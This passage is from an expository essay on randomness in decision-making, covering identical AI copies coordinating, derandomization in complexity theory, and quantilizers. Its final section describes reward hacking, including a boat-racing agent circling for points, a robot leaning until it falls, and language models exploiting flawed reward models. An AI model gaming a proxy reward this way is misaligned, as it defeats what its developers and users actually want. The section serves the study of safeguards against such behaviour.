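p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The copies' chance of winning is greatest at p = 1/2, where they win half the time. Randomizing helps because a change in p changes what both copies do, so the payoff contains p², as it does for the absent-minded driver. The draws have to be independent, because two copies that run the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed make the same choice and still lose every time.

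If the copies can see that they matched and try again, each round separates them with probability 1/2. They need two rounds on average, and the chance that they still match after ten is 1 in 1,024.

Copies that can exchange messages don't need to rely on luck in the final choice. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, which gives the agents a ranking. This raised success in the two-copy game from about 50 percent to 100 percent. In a simulated combat task, agents with ordinary random noise in their networks but no ranking won no games.

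### Electing a leader

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to make identical machines in a ring choose a leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic method can do it. The machines start in the same state, and if they run in step, they send and receive the same messages. They therefore always move to the same next state, so if one declares itself leader, they all do.

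Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh published a randomized solution in 1981. Each machine draws a number and sends it around the ring. If one machine has the highest number, it becomes leader, and if several tie for highest, only those draw again. With three machines drawing from 1 to 3, the first round produces a leader in 15 of the 27 possible draws. The machines need to know the size of the ring because, without names, a machine can recognize its own returning message only by counting steps.

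Classic Ethernet networks use a similar idea. When two devices transmit at once, both messages fail, and if both retried after the same delay, they would collide forever. Each device therefore waits a random number of time slots, either 0 or 1 after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, and 0 to 7 after the third. The chance that all three retries collide is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 64. A device can exploit this by always waiting zero slots, because the other device then either collides with it again or transmits after it.

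It is easy to write a rule that seems to separate two copies but doesn't. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players try to choose the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers numbered in a different hidden order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reasoned that if both players keep switching to the lever the other just chose, they will swap forever, so exactly one should switch. It proposed that each player start at the lever it sees as number 1 and switch only after seeing the other at a higher number than its own. But each player sees every other lever as higher than 1, so if they start at different levers, both switch.

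If they start at different levers, however, each sees the other at a number above 1, so both switch. Each then sees the other at lever 1, which is lower, so both stay where they are for good. The rule succeeds only if they start at the same lever, which has a 1 in 5 chance. If each player instead tossed a coin to decide whether to switch, exactly one would switch half the time, and they would meet after an average of two tosses each.

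### Names and roles instead of coins

Copies with different names don't need randomness. A rule such as "the lower serial number goes first" separates them at once, without collisions.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, compared the two approaches using the dining philosophers, a standard computing problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork first, nobody can eat. Five language models got stuck in 25 to 90 percent of games when they acted simultaneously, while agents choosing legal actions at random got stuck in 13 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck most often, but it never got stuck in 20 games when its prompt told it to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork. It also never got stuck when even-numbered seats reached right first and odd-numbered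 seats reached left.

Giving identical agents different labels helps only if they use the labels to divide the work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to collect eight balls in at most ten steps. If both copies reached for the same ball, neither got it. At temperature zero the copies never finished the task, even when one was labeled Leader and the other Follower. Both reached for the same ball, observed the collision and changed their choices in the same way.

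At a temperature of 0.7, asking each copy to predict the other's move raised the share of tasks that pairs finished from 41 to 73 percent. A prompt that made each copy use the two roles to work out how to divide the balls raised the share to 99 percent.

In Yuan and colleagues' task with eight balls, two simple programs that drew evenly from the remaining balls would finish about 98 percent of the time, almost as often as the agents with roles. Yuan and colleagues argue that random separation is unreliable, because two agents drawing from the same distribution over eight balls collide at least one time in eight. The probability of avoiding every collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 percent, but the task allows six wasted steps. Randomness works much worse when the copies must sometimes act together. If both had to reach for the same ball, the simple programs would almost never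 finish, while the agents that reasoned from their roles always did.

### Many copies of one AI model

Copies of one AI model that get the same input and use greedy decoding almost always make the same choice. A way of breaking ties that is harmless in one copy can therefore send thousands of copies to the same supplier or road.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two respondents give the same answer to requests such as "name any city in the world". The respondents were 301 people and 16 language models. Some were only asked to pick, while others were told they would be rewarded for matching another respondent or for differing from one.

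| Pair | Just picking | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models usually avoided obvious answers, but copies tended to avoid them in the same way. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself reduced agreement by only two percentage points. Higher temperatures made copies better at giving different answers but worse at giving matching ones, and people were still better at differing. Having models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random worked better, with copies agreeing 12 percent of the time.

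*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on single-round games in which each model was told that the other player was a copy. Games that reward different choices were the hardest, and several small open models scored close to the worst possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well. Copies with identical prompts can't choose differently more than half the time in a two-choice game, so these two models probably used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" in their prompts.

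Copying can even make a better model a worse investment. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Each agent on the less crowded side gained 1 point, and each agent on the other side lost 1. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Agents running Pro | Average points per round, Pro | Average points per round, Flash-Lite |
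|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

If all 11 agents tossed fair coins, each would lose 0.25 points per round on average. A single Pro agent did better than that, but six Pro agents that lean the same way form a majority and so tend to lose together. The experiment had only one to three runs per setting, and the single Pro agent's advantage could be chance. The loss with six was larger and appeared in both runs.

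Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number, but this didn't restore Pro's advantage. Pro's choices matched the simple rule "choose A if the number is below one half" in only 58 percent of calls; ignoring the number would give 50 percent. The right amount of randomizing also depends on how many copies there are. A single Pro agent should not randomize at all, but if 6 in 11 agents ran Pro, each Pro agent would have to replace about 86 percent of its choices with coin flips to stay ahead, according to their formula for large populations.

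Copies of an agent that crowd into the same choice can spread out by randomizing independently, but this doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If false news makes each copy of a trading model 90 percent likely to sell, about 90 percent of them will sell even if each one randomizes independently.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that even different models share such tendencies. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. If what remains has variance σ² for one model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average over N models is

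(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In the data, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. In market simulations, adding more model-based traders brought prices closer to true value when their information was good. When every trader read the same false commentary, a market made up only of these models had pricing errors five to seven times as large as those in a market of random traders.

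### Lotteries for scarce goods

When many institutions use the same model, its correlated choices can also hurt the people it ranks. Suppose three employers each interview the top 25 percent of applicants according to the same model, so the same 75 percent are rejected everywhere. If each employer instead picked its 25 percent by a separate lottery with equal odds, only 0.75³, or 42 percent, would get no interviews, but the employers would learn nothing from the applications.

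Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for a weighted lottery instead. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a good because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery gives each a chance, while any fixed choice ignores one claim. Broome adds that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so chances should rise with the strength of the claim.

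An obvious objection to lotteries is that they discard information about need or merit. Suppose a kidney would save one patient with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25, and neither would survive without it. Giving it to the first patient saves 0.75 lives on average. A lottery that uses those probabilities as each patient's chance of getting the kidney saves 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Brad Hooker, another philosopher, also thinks that if one person will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a lottery.

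Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, the top 125 get places outright and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with the aim of helping people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. About 63 percent of the people with the highest predicted risk were in this group, compared with 44 percent of everyone in the data. The lottery lowered that 63 percent by only 0.8 percentage points. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, a lottery that lowered it by about 2 points cut the share of people rejected by all of them by more than a fifth.

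They lost even less when they based the lottery on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data, gave places to people whom every version selected, and held a lottery among those whom only some versions selected. For one type of model, this randomized 32 percent of the places and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

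Jain and colleagues suggest that when predictions are uncertain, the apparent loss may not be real. Uncertainty alone doesn't establish this, since following a rough prediction still works better on average than ignoring it if the prediction is right more often than chance. Their argument is stronger where many institutions repeat the same error, or where giving people a chance matters in itself. In the second case, the fairness of the draw is part of the outcome, so a lottery doesn't contradict the proof against coin flips. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on a comparison with other people.

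Institutions can sometimes reduce shared errors without discarding information. In a hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both systems read only CVs, 69 percent of each firm's hires are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads reference letters, the figure is 73 percent for both firms. If each firm chose its source by tossing a coin, they would choose different sources half the time and average 71 percent, so they would do better to agree on who reads which.

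## When the randomness can be removed: derandomization

Identical agents often don't need to randomize once they have names or roles. Computer scientists try to remove randomness from algorithms too. Derandomization means replacing a randomized program with a deterministic one that does the same job about as efficiently. Whether this is possible depends largely on whether the program uses randomness to find something out or to hide something from an opponent.

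Suppose a program has to decide whether two long formulas in x always give the same result, and multiplying them out would take too long. It can pick a random whole number from 1 to 10,000 and compare the formulas at that value of x. If they are different polynomials of degree 100 or less, they agree at no more than 100 values of x, so one check misses the difference at most 1 percent of the time. Five independent checks all miss it at most once in 10 billion times. The formulas don't change in response to the draws, so the program doesn't need to keep the draws secret.

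In matching pennies, by contrast, Ann draws at random to hide her move, so her draws have value only while Bob doesn't know them.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². BPP contains the problems that a program with random draws can solve in polynomial time with at most a 1/3 chance of error on every input. Running the program repeatedly with new draws and taking the majority answer can make that chance arbitrarily small.

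L and BPL limit memory. A problem is in L if a deterministic program can solve it with working memory proportional to log n, which is enough to store a few positions in the input. BPL allows random draws with the same amount of memory, again with at most a 1/3 chance of error, and requires polynomial time. In both classes, the program can reread its input freely, and the input doesn't count as memory.

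### One string of bits for every input

Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that for each input length, one fixed string of bits can replace the random draws on every input of that length. Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers shows why. The test uses random draws to look for evidence that a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. It never rejects a prime, and one round misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 51 rounds all miss it with probability at most 4⁻⁵¹, or 2⁻¹⁰². About 2¹⁰⁰ numbers fit in 100 bits. The average number of them on which a random string of draws fails is therefore at most

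2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰² = 1/4

If more than a quarter of the strings failed on at least one number, this average would be higher than 1/4. So at least three quarters of the strings give the right answer for every 100-bit number.

The same count works for any program in BPP. If a program is wrong a third of the time, the majority answer of 1,200 runs is wrong with probability below 2⁻¹⁰¹, so at least half of the strings never fail on a 100-bit input. For primality testing, mathematicians have found specific numbers that can replace the random draws. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster showed in 2015 that Rabin's test gives the right answer for every number up to about 3 × 10²³, which includes all 64-bit numbers, when it uses the first 12 primes.

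A programmer can safely publish such a string, because no input makes the program fail when it uses that string.

Ann has no such string in matching pennies. Whatever moves she fixes for 100 rounds, Bob can win every round by showing the other side each time. Adleman's count fails here because a random list does badly too often, given how many lists Bob could play. Against any one of his 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, it loses at least 60 of the 100 rounds about 3 percent of the time. Ann can't reduce the 3 percent by playing again and taking the majority result, because she still pays for every round she loses.

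Adleman's theorem shows that a good string exists, but it doesn't prove that P equals BPP. Testing a candidate on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would be hopeless, and each input length may need its own string. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) explain in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* that a suitable list of devices, one for each length, makes even some problems that no single program can solve easy, because the list already contains the answers.

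### Random-looking bits from hard problems

In the late 1980s Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson found a way to replace the draws without searching for a perfect string. They used a pseudorandom generator. Cheng and Wu (2026), in *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL*, give the usual definition for programs with little memory, and the same formula serves for programs with little time. A generator G fools a program B to within ε if

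|Pr[B(x) = 1] − Pr[B(G(r)) = 1]| ≤ ε

where x is a long string of truly random bits and r is a short random seed.

If the seed is short enough, the program can do without random bits by running once for each possible seed and taking the majority answer. A 20-bit seed, for example, requires 1,048,576 runs. If truly random bits lead to a wrong answer at most a third of the time and ε is 0.1, at most about 43 percent of the seeds lead to a wrong answer, so the majority is right. A seed of c × log₂ n bits requires nᶜ runs, which still takes only polynomial time.

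Nisan and Wigderson produce the long string from a yes-or-no function that is hard to compute. They apply the function to many selections of the seed's bits, any two of which share few bits, and join the answers in a row. If a fast program could tell this row from truly random bits, someone could turn the program into a small circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) that predicts the function's value better than chance, which is impossible if the function is hard enough. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that a weaker kind of hardness is enough. As Ladha and colleagues state the theorem, P equals BPP if some problem that a program can solve in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size.

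Such a generator cannot hide a move from an opponent with as much computing time as the agent. It can be slower than the programs it fools, and it has so few seeds that the opponent can try them all, as the attackers did with the online poker shuffle.

Randomness would also be removable if hard problems turned out to be easy, in the sense that P equalled NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the key formula from a proof by Clemens Lautemann. Suppose a program uses 5,000 random bits and is almost never wrong. When the right answer is yes, nearly all strings of bits make the program answer yes, and 5,000 shifted copies of this set, each made by flipping the same chosen bits in every string, can cover all possible strings. When the right answer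 is no, so few strings lead to a yes that 5,000 copies cannot cover all possible strings. The right answer is therefore yes exactly when some choice of 5,000 shifts covers every string, a condition that involves no probabilities. If P equalled NP, a fast program could check this condition, so P would equal BPP too.

According to Ladha and colleagues, it was still unknown in July 2026 whether P equals BPP. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (October 2026) treats the equality as an assumption. John Gill, who defined BPP in the 1970s, conjectured that the two classes differ. For a time most researchers agreed, because several problems had fast randomized solutions but no known fast deterministic ones. Testing for primes was the best-known example until Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time method in 2002. Most computer scientists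 now believe that P equals BPP, mainly because they find the condition in the Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem plausible.

But beliefs about hardness can be wrong. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. The condition for P to equal BPP could still hold, because it needs only one problem that is hard enough, and there are candidates other than 3-SAT.

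### What researchers derandomized in 2026

OpenAI's proof that L equals BPL shows that any yes-or-no problem a randomized algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input, can also be solved without randomness using memory proportional to log n. For example, suppose a maze has 1,000 rooms with three doors each, and a walker wants to know whether she can reach the exit. If she can, choosing doors at random takes her there within 3 million steps on average, so a walk of 9 million steps misses the exit at most a third of the time. She needs to remember only her room number and step count, about 34 bits, whereas recording which rooms she has visited would take 1,000 bits. Romas Aleliunas and colleagues published this randomized method in 1979, and in 2005 Omer Reingold found a deterministic one that also needs memory proportional only to log n.

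Progress on BPL as a whole was slower. *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026) reviews the history. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. If we ignore constant factors, a deterministic method from 1983 needed 20², or 400, bits of memory to replace any BPL program. Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced this to 20^1.5, or about 89, in 1999, and William Hoza reduced it to about 43 in 2021. OpenAI's proof reduces it to 20. OpenAI first released the proof without a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and added one by October 15, according to Computational Complexity.

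BPL programs read each coin flip only once, unless they store the result. A program that could reread its earlier flips could consult a long random string without storing it in memory. Cheng and colleagues prove that rereading each flip a fixed number of times does not let programs solve more problems, so L also contains the problems that such programs can solve. For programs that can reread flips without limit, the known proof that the flips are unnecessary depends on an unproved assumption about circuits.

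In June 2026 five researchers derandomized a parallel algorithm for bipartite matching. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a dating problem, in which the task is to pair off n men and n women, if possible, given a list of who would be willing to date each other. One processor can do this in polynomial time. With polynomially many processors, a randomized method from the 1980s needs only a fixed power of log n steps. NC is the class of problems that deterministic methods can solve this fast with polynomially many processors.

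The older method uses random draws much as identical agents do. If several complete pairings exist, each processor might work out part of a different one, and the parts wouldn't fit together. To prevent this, the method gives each possible couple a random weight. With 50 possible couples and whole-number weights from 1 to 100, exactly one complete pairing has the lowest total weight at least half the time, and all the processors can look for that one. The 2026 method is as fast without random draws.

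In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the randomness from the fastest method for finding a minimum spanning tree, such as the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas. The randomized method took time proportional to the size of the input. The best previous deterministic method was slower by a factor that grows without limit but stays at 4 or below for any input a computer could store. The practical gain is therefore small, although the question had been open for decades.

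OpenAI's October release also includes a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of its computer science results. The standard fast methods use random draws.

### Why a tiny learner still gains from its coin

L = BPL doesn't conflict with the two-state learner's gain from its coin. The theorem lets a deterministic program use several times as much memory as a randomized one, but the learner has only one bit. For a record of a million flips, memory proportional to log n is some multiple of 20 bits, so a program can count the tails and decide which kind of coin would be more likely to produce that many.

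The learner also sees each flip only once, while a program in L can go back over its input. The restaurant owner who counts her different customers needs a random hash function only because she sees each visit once and keeps no list. If she has the year's 10,000 receipts, she can count a receipt only when no earlier one has the same name. She needs to remember two positions and a running total, which take about 42 bits. This method needs no randomness, but it takes up to 50 million comparisons.

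An AI agent with a complete log of what it has seen is in the same position as the owner with the drawer. If software has deleted the agent's older messages, L = BPL is no reason to expect that the agent can work without making random choices.

### Black boxes and requests that arrive one at a time

Randomness provably can't be removed from some problems, even if P equals BPP. Examples include some black-box problems, in which a program can't read a description of its input and can only ask questions about it. Aaronson's string of hidden ones is a simple case. A more dramatic one is estimating the volume of a convex shape, one without dents or holes, in 100 dimensions, when the program can ask only whether a given point lies inside the shape.

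György Elekes showed in 1986 that deterministic programs do very badly at estimating the volume of a convex shape by asking whether points lie inside it. Suppose the answer is yes for every point in a ball of radius 1 and no for every point outside it. After q yes answers, the shape could be the whole ball or just the smallest convex shape containing the q points. A deterministic program can't tell which, because it asks the same questions and gets the same answers in both cases.

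To compare the two volumes, draw a line from the ball's centre to each of the q points, and draw a small ball with that line as its diameter. Together, the small balls cover the smallest convex shape. Each has a radius of at most 1/2, and so at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the big ball's volume. The two possible volumes therefore differ by a factor of at least

2¹⁰⁰ / q

After a billion questions, this is still about 10²¹. In 1989 Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed that a program that walks at random inside the shape can get a good estimate in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. A proof that P equals BPP wouldn't remove this advantage, because programs in those classes can read their whole input.

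Randomness can also help in online problems, where requests arrive one at a time and an algorithm must handle each before seeing the next. Suppose a program uses 101 pages of data, of which 100 fit in the computer's fast memory. When the program requests the missing page, which is called a miss, the computer has to load it and drop another. If a deterministic rule chooses which page to drop, an adversary who knows the rule can always request the page just dropped, so every request is a miss. A planner who knew all the requests in advance would drop the page needed furthest in the future and miss at most about once in 100 requests.

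An oblivious adversary has to fix the requests in advance, so it can't know which page a randomized rule has dropped. In the long run, the best randomized rule misses at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

times as often as the planner, and no rule can guarantee less. Coins have therefore improved the guarantee from a factor of 100 to about 5.

This improvement disappears if the adversary can see the program's actions. In 1990 Shai Ben-David, Allan Borodin, Richard Karp, Gábor Tardos and Avi Wigderson studied an adaptive offline adversary, which picks each request after seeing all of the program's earlier actions. They measured a program by the ratio of its cost to that of the best plan in hindsight. They proved that if a randomized program can guarantee some ratio against every such adversary, a deterministic program can guarantee the same ratio.

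The proof treats the problem as a game in which the adversary makes requests, the program responds, and both sides see everything. In any such finite game, one side has a deterministic plan that always wins. If no deterministic program could stay within the ratio, the adversary would have a plan that forces any program to exceed it, including a randomized program, however its coin flips came out. The theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find the deterministic program.

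It also doesn't apply to matching pennies or to predicting bits, because the agent has to move before it sees the adversary's current move. Hedge keeps its advantage over deterministic predictors even against an adversary who has seen all its earlier predictions.

### How few random bits does a game need?

An agent that has to hide its move needs some randomness, but perhaps very little. In 1994 Richard Lipton and Neal Young studied zero-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent draws a list of k moves from its optimal mixture and then, when it plays, picks one entry from the list with equal odds. For any single option of the opponent's, the chance of drawing a list whose average payoff falls more than ε short of the game's value is at most exp(−2kε²). If the opponent has N options, some list is good enough against all of them when

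N × exp(−2kε²) < 1

k > ln N / (2ε²)

For a million options and an error of 0.05, this is 13.8 / 0.005, or about 2,800 moves. Picking one takes 12 random bits. The argument is similar to Adleman's, except that the agent has to keep a whole list of strings and draw one in secret. The opponent may know the list.

The length of the list grows only with the logarithm of the number of the opponent's possible plans, so a few more random bits protect against far more opponents. If the opponent's plan is a program one million bits long, there are 2^1,000,000 possible plans. The list then needs about 139 million entries, and 28 random bits are enough to pick one. Each entry can be a plan for a whole series of rounds, because a program of that size is too small to contain the list.

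Small seeds are much riskier if a short program can generate the list. Suppose Ann draws 12 random bits once and uses a generator that Bob also has to turn them into 1,000 moves of matching pennies. Bob can write out all 4,096 possible sequences and, in each round, predict the next move in most of the sequences that match her play so far. Every wrong prediction rules out at least half of those sequences, so he is wrong at most 12 times and wins at least 988 rounds.

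Michele Budinich and Lance Fortnow showed in 2011 that players with unlimited computing time can come within ε of equilibrium over n rounds of matching pennies only if each has (1 − ε)n random coins. For 1,000 rounds and an ε of 0.1, each player needs 900 coins, so Ann saves only 100 compared with flipping one every round.

Players may need fewer coins when their opponents have limited computing time. Budinich and Fortnow proved that if both players have only polynomial time, they can play with far fewer coins than rounds if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographic generators depend on them. Under further assumptions, a player with more computing time than her opponent needs only about log n coins. She can use a slow generator of the kind Nisan and Wigderson designed, because her opponent doesn't have time to try its seeds.

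Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Jonathan Ullman extended the analysis to other repeated games in 2015. In zero-sum games where players must randomize, the number of coins must again grow in proportion to the number of rounds unless cryptographic generators exist. But in some games where the players' interests partly agree, a fixed number of coins is enough for a game of any length. The players can follow an agreed deterministic schedule for most of the game, because anyone who deviates faces a worse outcome at the end.

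If Ann picks her moves using a sound cryptographic generator with a secret 128-bit seed, an opponent testing a trillion seeds per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. An opponent with unlimited computing time could use Bob's method and be wrong at most 128 times.

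## Random choice as protection against a wrong objective

The proof against coin flips assumes that the agent's utilities measure what matters, which designers can rarely guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, never completing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a proxy at the expense of the real goal.

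*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Acceptability is an answer's true quality, and the reward is a flawed score that developers use in its place.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
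| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare one. This kind of error is expected because a learned reward is least reliable for outputs that were scarce in its training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a model towards those outputs.

If the model always gives C, the answer with the highest reward, acceptability is 0.4, which is worse than the 0.74 it averages without any optimization. If it instead draws at random from the best-scoring half of its usual answers, acceptability averages 0.88. C accounts for 2 of the 50 percentage points in that half and A for the other 48, so the model gives C 4 percent of the time and A 96 percent.

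### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this kind of agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer uses a base distribution γ that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their total probability under γ reaches q, and picks one of these at random with probability proportional to γ. It copies γ when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero.

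Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let c(a) be the action's harm, which can be any number from zero up. Actions in the top fraction have their base probability divided by q, and the rest have probability zero, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 100 times as often, or one time in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent. A maximizer has no such limit, since a single disastrous action at the top of its ranking makes disaster certain.

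The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why the utility function overrates them.

### The unknown harm as an opponent

This is a minimax argument in which the opponent chooses the harm. The opponent can see the agent's probabilities but not its draw, and must keep the average harm under γ at or below some number k. Its best attack is to put all the harm on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to γ. The agent's guaranteed value is then

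Σₐ Q(a) U(a) − k × maxₐ Q(a)/γ(a)

Under any limit on the ratio Q(a)/γ(a), the agent does best by setting the ratio to that limit for the top-ranked actions and to zero for the rest, which makes it a quantilizer.

For example, let utilities under γ be spread evenly from 0 to 1. A q-quantilizer averages 1 − q/2, so it guarantees

1 − q/2 − k/q

If k is 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. Copying the base distribution guarantees only 0.495.

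An agent that always picks the same action from the top fraction loses this protection. Suppose there are a million equally likely actions, one of them disastrous. The top 1 percent contains 10,000 actions, so a quantilizer choosing randomly among them takes the disastrous one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. An agent that always takes the 5,000th best action raises that action's probability from one in a million to 1, so disaster is certain if that action is the disastrous one. Carey points out that with a continuous range of actions, the possible loss from any fixed pick has no limit.

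A designer who believed the disastrous action was equally likely to have any rank would see no difference between the two agents, as the proof against coin flips implies. Randomizing helps a designer who would rather not rely on that belief. It also helps when someone can plant a harmful option at a chosen rank but can't predict the draw.

The guarantee covers only objectives that overrate actions. Carey proves that if the objective can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Some of people's ordinary actions may have large unrecorded benefits that offset the unrecorded harms of other actions, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If benefits are unlimited but harm has a known ceiling, either copying or maximizing gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

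Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the human demonstrations that scored best on a flawed objective. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned forward, so the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

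### The penalty in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on human preferences commonly use an objective with a similar effect. They first train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that the main training then typically penalizes departures from a reference model, often the same model before this stage, to keep it from exploiting the reward model's errors. For each prompt, the training looks for probabilities π that maximize

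Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far π has moved from the reference model. The optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

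β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π* itself.

If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, this would be the softmax formula with temperature β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result through physics and control theory and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

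A quantilizer cuts off everything below a threshold, while this optimum shifts probability gradually towards answers with higher rewards. If rewards span a range of 1, the shift can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.22 that is about 94, close to the limit of 100 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If rewards have no upper limit, the multiplier can be arbitrarily large.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a model can earn an enormous average reward while staying very close to the reference model and being no more useful. This can happen when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x², and the extreme rewards are all errors. Answers with rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100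 million. Raising this to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Rewards above a million start with a probability of one in a trillion, and raising this to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, for a KL divergence of about 0.00015.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality. In that case, weakening the penalty can make true quality as high as you like, as long as quality has no upper limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. In one test, they searched for a token sequence with an unusually high reward. Using it 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so they don't attribute the success of this kind of training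 to the penalty alone.

Quantilizers also work poorly when reward errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that when these errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, selecting only answers above a very high reward threshold brings average quality back to that of the reference model. The limit on harm still holds, but the agent takes on extra risk for almost no benefit.

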